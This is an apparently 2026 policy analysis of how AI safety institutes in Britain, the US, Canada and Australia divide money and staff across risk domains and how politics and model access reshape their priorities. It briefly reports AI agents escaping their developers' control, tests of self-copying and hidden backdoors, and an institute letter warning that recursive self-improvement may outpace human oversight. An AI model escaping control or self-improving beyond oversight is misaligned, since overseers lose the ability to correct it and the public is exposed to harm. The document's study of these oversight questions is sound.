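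Strict priority ranking can damage the information it relies on. Users who get no response stop reporting problems, and a supervisor who sees fewer complaints may conclude that the problem has shrunk. Scoring reports one at a time also hides harms that are large only in total. In the example with four risks, fraud causes 500 units of harm a year, more than the expected harm from hospital cyberattacks. But that harm is spread over 20 million victims, so each complaint represents a tiny fraction of a unit and would rank last every month.

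The simulation shows that this could happen, but it is weaker evidence that it does. Cebrian and colleagues chose the inputs to resemble earlier studies, and some of the results follow directly from those inputs. They set the damage scale for experts' reports at five times that for users' reports, so a policy that prioritises damage was bound to favour experts. They also assumed that experts never report problems with privacy, bias or misinformation, although real experts do.

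Cebrian and colleagues then tried their method on 152,296 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. High-priority cases again got attention sooner, and legal and bias problems were near the front. This is a weak check because software estimated the damage from how toxic the language was, so a polite conversation about growing a dangerous pathogen would score low. The researchers themselves call for data from real supervisory bodies.

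A supervisor could test for the problem by setting aside a small part of its capacity, perhaps a tenth, to review reports picked at random from the bottom of the list. If six of 20 such reports described the same fault in the same chatbot, staff would have found a widespread harm that no individual score had revealed.

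## Where do the money and staff go?

Public records are much clearer about how much money an AI safety institute receives than about how it divides that money between risks. The main British and American budget documents don't break down spending by risk domain. Outsiders have to piece the division together from grants, contracts, job advertisements and published tests, each of which leaves out something important.

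### One line in the British budget

The £66 million a year that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes was its allocation for the financial year 2025/26. DSIT (2025), the science department that ran the institute at the time, planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total, "to maintain current operations". That is a cut of 9% in the first year, and if prices then rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy only what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. Until ministers found more money in October 2026, the institute could have started a team in a new domain only by shrinking something else.

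The plan gives a single figure for the institute, with no breakdown. DSIT warned that its figures were only a guide, because it may move research money between years or take it from programmes that underspend.

The department's annual report and accounts (DSIT, 2026) add little. The department and its agencies spent £15.5 billion in 2025/26. The main spending tables list the Met Office and the broadband programme but not the institute, whose £66 million would be about 0.4% of the total. In the text, DSIT credits the institute with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models, agreeing access with the major developers and publishing its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers AI abilities in fields including cyber, chemistry and biology.

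The accounts are also a poor guide to the institute's results. DSIT put the institute's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust". The only indicator for that outcome is the share of adults who recently came across potentially harmful material online, which was 66% in mid-2025. An institute that tests whether models help with nerve agents could do its job perfectly without affecting that share.

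Spending will also soon become harder to compare across years. The government closed DSIT in 2026 and split its work among three departments, as the GOV.UK page *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* records. The institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly, so its later spending will presumably appear in different accounts.

### Grants, contracts and vacancies

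Grants are the easiest part of the British institute's spending to trace, because it announces them by programme:

| Programme | Total | Largest grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | Up to £4 million | £200,000 | Protecting society and critical infrastructure from AI-related risks |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £200,000 | Four problems in AI security |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million | £1 million | Making AI systems behave as their developers intend |

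The £4 million total for systemic safety is a maximum, because AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the Challenge Fund's size as £5 million, which would cover at least 25 projects because AISI capped each award at £200,000. For alignment, AISI reports more than 60 projects, which works out at roughly £450,000 each.

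Alignment therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the money in the table, but much of that comes from outside the institute. Find Grant's *The Alignment Project* lists Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and two British research funders among the backers. OpenAI put in £5.6 million, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. That leaves around £21 million from the other backers, including the British institute. If the institute paid only a third of that, or £7 million, alignment would still be the largest of its three programmes.

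Joint funding gets more research for each pound of public money, but it also shifts overall spending towards subjects that companies and philanthropists already like. An AI company has commercial reasons to want systems that follow instructions, but much less reason to pay for a study of whether its chatbot makes people lonely. Joint funding also raises a question about independence, because OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to pay for a programme led by the body that tests their models. The conflict is fairly mild, since the money goes to outside researchers and the sums are small for companies of that size. It would be more serious if the institute came to rely on such partners to pay its own staff.

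Contracts give less detail than grants about where the money goes. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists a £5 million contract to support the institute's research and evaluations. The institute did not divide the contract into lots that suppliers could bid for separately, so the listing doesn't show how much of the money, if any, will go to hacking tests.

Job advertisements show which teams exist and what skills they use. In a vacancy that closed on 6 September 2026, AISI described a chemical and biological team made up of machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and biosecurity experts. This mix of specialists helps to explain why such a team is expensive to build, but the list does not give the team's size. A vacancy also does not prove that a team is growing, because the institute may be replacing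 someone who left.

### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, shortly before the Budget, HM Treasury announced several sums for protection against AI-related threats. News of the package could easily leave the impression that most of the money was for the institute. In fact the institute gets a little over a quarter of it:

| Item | Government money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 29% |
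| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | 24% |
| Monitoring for biological threats, and medical countermeasures | £65 million | 16% |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in cyber defence | £60 million | 14% |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will look for weaknesses in critical systems | £70 million | 17% |
| Total | £415 million | 100% |

Biology gets £165 million outside the institute, and cyber defence gets £130 million. The Treasury earmarked the institute's £120 million for testing, research and technical standards but did not split it between domains.

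The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, either. Spread over the four years of the existing plan, it would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £90 million a year. Spread over two years, it would double the annual budget to £120 million, after which it would fall sharply. Managers can hire permanent virologists with four-year funding, but they would do better to spend two-year funding on equipment, contractors or short studies.

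The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government advertises up to £300 million in backing for the lab, but up to £200 million of that comes from companies, mostly in kind. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab's staff can use credits to run models but not to pay salaries or rent a laboratory, and the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value to supply.

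The lab will also do a different job from the institute's biologists, who study how much a model could help an attacker. It will start with detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, which would mostly reduce the scale of an epidemic. The institute's tests can make an epidemic less likely if a company or ministry acts on the results. A government has reason to pay for both, but money for one is poor evidence that it values the other.

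Britain has also committed a billion pounds to its Network of National Biosecurity Centres, which deals with natural and accidental outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. The institute's entire budget is small by comparison. Similarly, the National Cyber Security Centre does much of the government's work on cyber attacks. If the institute turned out to have only ten biologists, ministers might still consider biological attacks important but have decided that the next pound for biology does more good outside the institute.

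The Treasury also announced £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industries. This research overlaps with the work of the institute's societal resilience team, but the Treasury listed the money separately from the institute's funding.

### What the American centre's tasks would cost

The best public breakdown of an institute's costs comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants Congress to give the US centre more money. Its analysts grouped the work that the White House's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had assigned to the centre into four streams. To estimate the staff each stream would need, they talked to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared their numbers with those of bodies such as the British institute. They estimated that an "equipped" centre, which could do all of the work, would cost $84 million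 a year, and a "limited" one $26 million.

| Stream of work | Cost in the $84 million version | What the $26 million version would drop or cut back |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | Work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and hackathons |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | Everything beyond basic evaluations and baseline standards |
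| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | Wider and more frequent testing, and most of the help for intelligence agencies in deciding what to look for |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | Adding AI incidents to industry standards for emergency response, and active protection of AI companies' secrets |

The four streams add up to $52 million. Most of the remaining $32 million covers managers, support staff, overheads and outside contracts. IFP budgets a little under $6 million for computing, or 8% of its staff and overhead costs. That may be too little for testing AI agents on long tasks.

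Staff are by far the largest cost. IFP assumes each employee costs about $350,000 a year, with $195,200 for salary and the rest for associated costs. Judging from the totals, the limited centre would have roughly 60 people and the equipped one about 180. IFP uses the same rate for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

The smaller centre would keep its core tests, which examine new American and foreign models for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, for cyber risks, and for Chinese propaganda and hidden backdoors. Its staff would lose much of their ability to act on the results. They could hold meetings twice a year and send a small team to international standards bodies, but they would have little part in a proposed centre through which banks and utilities would warn each other about AI-enabled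 attacks. Keeping the tests is understandable, because staff must identify a risk before they can warn others about it. But an institute without enforcement powers depends on the contacts that the limited version would cut.

Actual funding is well below the cost of either version. IFP puts it at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from a $10 million federal technology fund loan spread over two years. For 2027 the White House requested $27 million, which would pay for little more than the limited centre. Representative Obernolte's figure of close to $100 million a year is about a fifth higher than the cost of the equipped centre. These two figures are close enough to suggest a shared view of what a full centre involves, though they are not independent if Obernolte's office and IFP consulted the same people.

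IFP makes a much weaker comparison when it calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending. Testing a model for hacking skills costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. A larger country may have more to protect, but it does not need ten times as many tests of the same model.

Congress could raise the centre's funding directly or pass the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work, including the centre's. Without Congress, officials could move money within NIST's $1.1 billion account for laboratory research, of which IFP considers roughly 70% flexible, or draw on a Commerce Department fund for one-off costs. Other agencies could also buy evaluations from the centre. Each source would affect priorities differently,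 because a foundation would favour work its donors like, while an agency would pay for tests of the risks it already handles.

The costing divides the money by task, not by risk, so it does not show how much of the $24.6 million for evaluations and standards would go to biology. But the staffing assumptions give some clues. IFP expects the departments of energy and homeland security to share the work of building tests for weapons of mass destruction. It assigns few people to tests of general ability because companies already do them well. It thinks research on backdoors could use many more staff, but keeps the number down because people outside government can do much of it. In each case IFP is reasoning from comparative advantage, so a small staff does not mean that it considers the risk small.

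The White House's request for 2027 consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for expansion. The expansion would pay for rapid testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assessments of AI progress at home and abroad. Much of the new money would go to following foreign competition, which is closer to the focus areas the centre published in March 2026 than to the "demonstrable risks" of its 2025 instruction. But rapid testing could also cover those risks, so the change of emphasis may be smaller than the wording suggests.

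### Canada and Australia

The public figures for smaller institutes are mostly totals. Canada's C$50 million pledge is a single sum. The Canadian institute does spend something on alignment, since it helped pay for the Alignment Project, a fund run from London. The list of backers does not show how much each gave.

At the American cost per employee, assuming an exchange rate of 65 US cents, the Australian institute's A$7.5 million a year would pay for about 14 people and nothing else. Australian salaries may be lower, but even 25 people could not staff six domains properly. Because the institute is so small, its broad remit is probably a worse guide to its priorities than the two projects Charlton singled out in July, which are on groups of interacting agents and on human oversight of capable systems.

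### Which British domains get the most visible work?

The British institute's public work is very uneven across its six domains. The table lists the clearest sign of activity in each. The entries come from different dates and measure different things, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Domain | Clearest public sign of work |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | More than 80 automated tests, plus sessions in which experts probe a model's limits |
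| Autonomous systems | 50 test tasks on self-copying, and a large share of the alignment research |
| Dual-use science | A specialist chemical and biological team, with most details secret |
| Human influence | A June 2026 benchmark on whether AI systems admit to being AI |
| Societal resilience | 20 seed grants, worth up to £4 million |
| Criminal misuse | A set of requests for help with crime, which tests whether models refuse |

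Cyber misuse has the most detailed programme. The AI Security Institute runs the automated tests, works with the National Cyber Security Centre to identify damaging attacks, and defines the abilities a model would need to carry them out. It also planned to build practice networks closer to those of real companies and industrial plants, and to compare how well unskilled people attack systems with and without an AI model. Autonomous systems probably come next, or first if alignment grants count under that domain. The choice of these two domains fits the institute's published factors.

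The institute's work on criminal misuse looks much more limited. Its researchers sent models many versions of requests such as how to embezzle from an employer without auditors noticing, and used another model to grade the answers as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The agenda acknowledges that the tests used only text, allowed only one exchange, and measured whether the model complied, not whether the answer would help a criminal. They would provide little evidence about voice cloning, or about whether a fraudster could get help over several messages. The researchers planned to add images, audio and video, along with studies of human participants.

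The £4 million for societal resilience is also small for the range of subjects it covers, since it is spread over 20 projects on topics as different as unstable markets and overreliance on AI. Low funding is less worrying here than it would be for work that needs classified information, because outside researchers can do much of the work on resilience.

The AI Security Institute's summary of its own work is a poor guide to what it works on. The seven example research areas on its website leave out dual-use science and criminal misuse, but the September vacancy shows that the institute was still recruiting for dual-use science. There is no equally clear evidence that its work on criminal misuse continued. The institute may have reduced that work, moved it into another team or left it off a short list.

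Three of the seven examples (safeguards, alignment and control) are ways of making systems safer rather than risk domains. A researcher who finds a way round a model's refusals helps to protect against biological attacks, hacking and fraud at the same time, and there is no obvious rule for dividing her salary between the three. Even the institute's managers may therefore be unable to say precisely what share of its money and staff goes to each domain.

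### Why publications and costs mislead

Publication counts are an unreliable way to fill the gaps in spending and staffing data, although anyone can compile them. Of four consecutive posts on the AI Security Institute's website from May and June 2026, two were about partnerships with Germany and Australia, one released engineering tools, and one introduced the benchmark on whether AI systems admit to being AI. None was about hacking or biological weapons, but it is hard to believe that the institute did no work on either during those five weeks.

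Secrecy distorts a longer count in the same direction. Suppose a biology team of 30 people writes 12 reports in a year but publishes only two, because the rest contain details that could help an attacker. A human influence team of eight writes six and publishes them all. Human influence then appears to get three times as much attention as biology, even though biology has nearly four times as many staff. The error is largest for the gravest risks, because publishing results about them can do the most harm. A critic who relies on publications could therefore accuse an institute of neglecting the risk it spends most on.

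Secrecy also protects an institute from criticism when its work is weak. If a biology team is poor, or has lost half its staff, outsiders can't tell, because an excellent team would say just as little in public. The institute can brief ministers and security officials, who may be able to judge the team's quality, but Parliament and the public mostly have to take the institute's word.

Spending figures would be better than publication counts, but they would also be flawed because some kinds of evidence cost more than others. The 2025 trial of novices doing laboratory work cost $1.9 million and gave one main result. A hacking test is software, so staff can rerun it on the next model for little more than the cost of computing. If such a test costs $50,000 to build, the money for one trial would pay for 38 of them. An institute that considered biology and hacking equally important might still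 spend several times as much on biology, or might accept cheaper, weaker evidence there.

The timing of costs also differs. IFP expects evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates, so that engineers can later move to other work. That seems optimistic when models improve quickly enough to pass most of a test within a year or two, after which the test no longer distinguishes strong models from stronger ones. If IFP is right, a domain's budget could fall after the first few years even though its priority stayed the same. If it is wrong, cyber tests will need constant rebuilding and will cost more than they appear to.

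Grant sizes should be read with the same caution. The average alignment project received more than twice the maximum for a systemic safety project. Part of the gap may reflect the institute's priorities, but alignment researchers often have to train and run models, and seed grants are deliberately small because they fund early work on an idea. The number of staff working on each domain would be a fairer measure than any of these, though it would still understate the institute's attention to a subject such as teenagers' use of chatbots if the institute paid a university to study it.

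## What makes institutes change their priorities?

Most of the large changes in institutes' priorities since 2025 have come from outside. Ministers have given institutes new instructions, the White House has interrupted access to models, and AI companies have built models with new abilities. Without outside interference, priorities would probably change slowly, because an institute that has hired a team of virologists, for example, has a reason to keep studying viruses.

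### New names and new instructions

In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its remit no longer covered bias or freedom of speech. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Critics feared that nobody would deal with the harms it dropped.

The new name doesn't describe the institute's later work well. In 2025, the year it was renamed, the institute began work on societal resilience, most of which has little to do with security. After that year's changes, it might investigate the harm to people who rely too heavily on chatbots, but would no longer investigate biased systems that cut people's benefits.

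The Commerce Department created the American institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, under President Trump. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The change was substantive because it came with the instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks".

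Critics had objected before the name changed. In Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), a former senior Commerce official said that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do little harm at first, but that seeing less of the most powerful models would be dangerous later. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned about losing technical staff.

The centre did not lose access to the models in the way the official feared. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit its new instructions, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its staff also grew from around a dozen in October 2024 to roughly 30 by August 2026, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT.

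The centre's second name change was part of a government-wide change in vocabulary. In September 2026, Trump said he would officially rename AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" did not describe the technology accurately (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The centre then became CAISSI, with the last two letters standing for "super intelligence". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as part of an effort to shift the narrative about AI. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call it more aspirational than accurate.

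The centre's change of name seems to have had no effect on its priorities. The mission sentence on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is the same as the older one on Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* page, except that "SI" has replaced "AI".

### The American centre and the White House

Control over the centre's work changed more than its mission did. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order about the most advanced models. It told the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). One of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), decides which models are powerful enough for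 the process to cover, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal story, reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. They acted amid concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The concern is fair, since a report that a model is unusually good at breaking into power stations would interest attackers as well as defenders.

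It is a weaker reason for withholding other findings. Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June to ask that publication resume. He pointed out that the centre had published details of serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that businesses could avoid them. Withholding such a warning leaves the model's users exposed to the flaws.

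The restrictions went beyond reports. In August, KEYT carried CNN's account that staff had been ordered to stop communicating with the public and were barred even from meeting with other agencies. Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA. Others replied that only the centre had the right staff and the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

In November ABC News published an Associated Press report that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt has not covered everything. NIST is inviting comments on the centre's draft guide to uplift studies and lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

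Some critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that someone could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. The account of the new reporting line comes from two anonymous former officials, so it is less certain than the halt in publication, which Congress began asking about in August.

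The centre's leadership has been unstable too. Collin Burns lasted four days as director in April before the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director. A government may reasonably worry about a tester with links to a company whose models he would test. But the removal could also have been part of a dispute over the military use of Anthropic's models, which had led the Pentagon to effectively blacklist the company in February. Either way, the next director will know that the White House can end the appointment quickly.

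### Seventeen days without early access

Britain's institute tests American models before release only because the companies agree to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to demand a model and would need legislation to gain that power. The American government can also stop a willing company from sharing its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, from users abroad, according to Straight Arrow News. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

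The British testers lost access in September. Anthropic offered its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations, so the institute did not get it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them.

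*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from Cairncross's office. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. If a model can break into software that American hospitals use, the government has good reason to want that software repaired before more people have the model. But the UK institute is a small body in an allied government, and its testers might have found faults that the Americans missed.

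The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap in access to Mythos 5.1 probably began earlier.

The institute lost only seventeen days, less than 5% of a year. The timing matters more, because staff could test the September models only after launch, and presumably only with the safety filters that ordinary customers face.

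Losing early access affects some risk domains more than others. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking depend heavily on early access, because the institute wants to find those abilities before an attacker does. A study of how teenagers use chatbots can start with products already on sale. If the companies withheld early access for a year, managers would have a practical reason to move staff to subjects they could study with public or open-weight models, even if the institute's criteria had not changed.

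The length of time testers have with a model also affects which risks they test for. Trump's June order asks companies to give the government their models up to 30 days before wider release, and an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. A laboratory trial like the eight-week one with novices would not fit into 30 days, so testers will tend to choose automated tests, which suit hacking better than biology.

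A British law could compel a reluctant company to share its models, but it would help less if a foreign government blocked the sharing. If the US government forbade Anthropic to share a model and British law required it, the company would have to break one of the two laws or keep the model out of Britain. So Cavanaugh and Camilleri's advice to build up work that doesn't need early access is sensible even if Parliament legislates.

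### A jump in hacking ability

New evidence can change an institute's priorities without an order from a minister. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations because of its potentially dangerous hacking abilities, according to The Daily Signal. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. An institute that reacted to the first headlines by building more tests of flaw-finding might have measured the ability that changed less.

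In Washington, the evidence changed who was in charge before it changed the centre's budget. The wider testing agreements followed in May and the executive order in June, but in November the centre still had the allocation Congress had approved before the jump. The order gave the NSA a leading role in work the centre might have expected to expand. When a risk starts to look like a threat to national security, it can attract more powerful agencies, and a small technical body may then lose influence over it.

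Britain did provide more money, though it is hard to tell how much of it was a response to hacking. The October package paid for cyber defence as well as for the institute. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, reports a further £500 million in the Budget to test frontier models, develop cyber defences that use AI, and protect schools, hospitals and councils. This probably overlaps with the October package, although the package also paid for biosecurity. By then ministers had other reasons to spend, including several incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control.

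### The letter about AI that builds AI

The British institute's letter of 29 November raised a less familiar risk, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which designs a better one still. AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, told the prime minister that this trend was accelerating. They wrote that recursive self-improvement with no people involved "has come a lot closer" over the previous few months, according to The Straits Times. People would have less time to check each new system and might understand less of how it worked.

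The directors concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but added that they "remain highly uncertain". The conclusion that Burnham read to the committee contains no probability, so an official could not use it to compare the expected harm from self-improvement with that from fraud. It is still useful for setting priorities, because if the directors are right about the limits of current safety techniques, funding only more tests would be a mistake. A test can reveal a dangerous system without giving anyone a way to control it, so research on alignment and control would deserve a larger share of the funding.

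Ministers responded within a day. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans for an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to AI companies.

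The announcement gave the institute new work without new money. The Budget came before the letter, so the letter cannot be the reason for the £500 million. Only a few days have passed, and ministers may still find more money. Until they do, experienced staff who draft standards or advise other governments will have less time for testing and research.

The news may have influenced the response as much as the letter did. A cyberattack had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The Bank of England had also just flagged risks from frontier models. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July.

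### Who should decide?

Ministers have a good claim to choose which risks an institute studies. Someone has to decide how much fraud is as bad as one death, or how much weight to give an uncertain catastrophe, and no experiment can settle such questions. Voters can remove a minister whose answers they dislike, but not a researcher. Burnham argued similarly that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Researchers would also be biased, since most people think their own subject is important.

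A minister can set an institute's priorities, for example by telling staff to study hacking and not bias, but should not influence the findings. Pressing staff to report a smaller danger than they measured misleads the voters who have to judge the government's record. Staff should also choose the methods, because a minister could otherwise get a reassuring result by insisting on an easy test.

It is harder to say who should decide what gets published. A government may have sound security reasons for keeping a result secret, or it may want to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders often can't tell which. Burnham asked the British institute to publish its letter, while American officials told their centre to stop publishing. The British outcome was better for the public, but it also depended on the government, since a prime minister who disliked the letter might have kept it private.

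Companies can put pressure on testers too. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a working group designed jointly with the companies under review is not independent enough, and that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists the administration's openness to outside interests and weakening of agencies among its reasons for distrust. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, perhaps because it values good testing or because it prefers a tester that cannot fine it. Strong political backing might protect the centre from company influence, but distance from politicians would not.

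### Protecting an institute's judgement

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that none of the American centre's many responsibilities is in statute, and argues that more money alone probably wouldn't give the centre enough authority. A law could give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its findings unless there was a specific security reason not to. Those provisions would have made it harder to remove a director after four days or to stop publication for months.

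A legal duty to publish would achieve little if the White House alone decided what counted as a security reason for withholding information, so a committee of Congress should be able to see whatever the centre withheld. The law should also avoid listing risk domains, because legislators may take years to amend a list while new models appear every few months. A domestic law would not guarantee access to another country's models.

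Extra capacity does not by itself protect an institute from political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger centre with its own high-security computers, which would help with a shortage of equipment. But the centre would stay inside the Commerce Department, so a commerce secretary could presumably redirect it as Lutnick did in 2025.

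Publishing reasons would cost less and would need no legislation. Whenever a government added or dropped a risk, it could publish a page stating the evidence it relied on and which body would now be responsible. Ministers could still make bad choices, but they would have to defend them. When Britain removed bias from its institute's remit, the page could have named the regulator that would take over, and Parliament could have asked that regulator for its plans.

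Governments may resist disclosing information about AI testing. The White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office had reached an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for information.

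Scheduled reviews make it easier to do slow work, because staff know that their project won't be dropped over the latest headline before the next review. But a long interval is risky when models change quickly. An institute that reviewed its priorities every January would not have reconsidered them until nine months after the April jump in hacking ability. Reviewing everything each month would be worse, since nobody would start a two-year study. A reasonable compromise is a full review once a year, with an early review of a single domain if a result passes a limit set in advance. For hacking, the limit might be the first time a model breaks into a practice network that every earlier model failed to break into.

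A reserve lets managers respond to a surprise without cancelling other projects. Its value depends on how often surprises come. Suppose an institute holds back £1 million that would avert 3 units of harm if staff spent it on ordinary work from January. If a surprise comes, the reserve averts 6 units. If none comes, managers spend it late in the year and avert only 2. With a probability *q* of a surprise, the reserve averts on average:

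6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q* units

That is more than 3 units whenever *q* is above 25%. A lower value of *q* would be hard to defend after a year that included the Mythos jump and the loss of early access.

Money alone may not be enough, because an institute cannot recruit a specialist in a week. Part of the reserve should be staff time, preferably from engineers who can work on several domains and whose usual projects can wait. Managers would also need to write down the evidence for each use of the reserve, or it would soon go to whichever risk was in the news.
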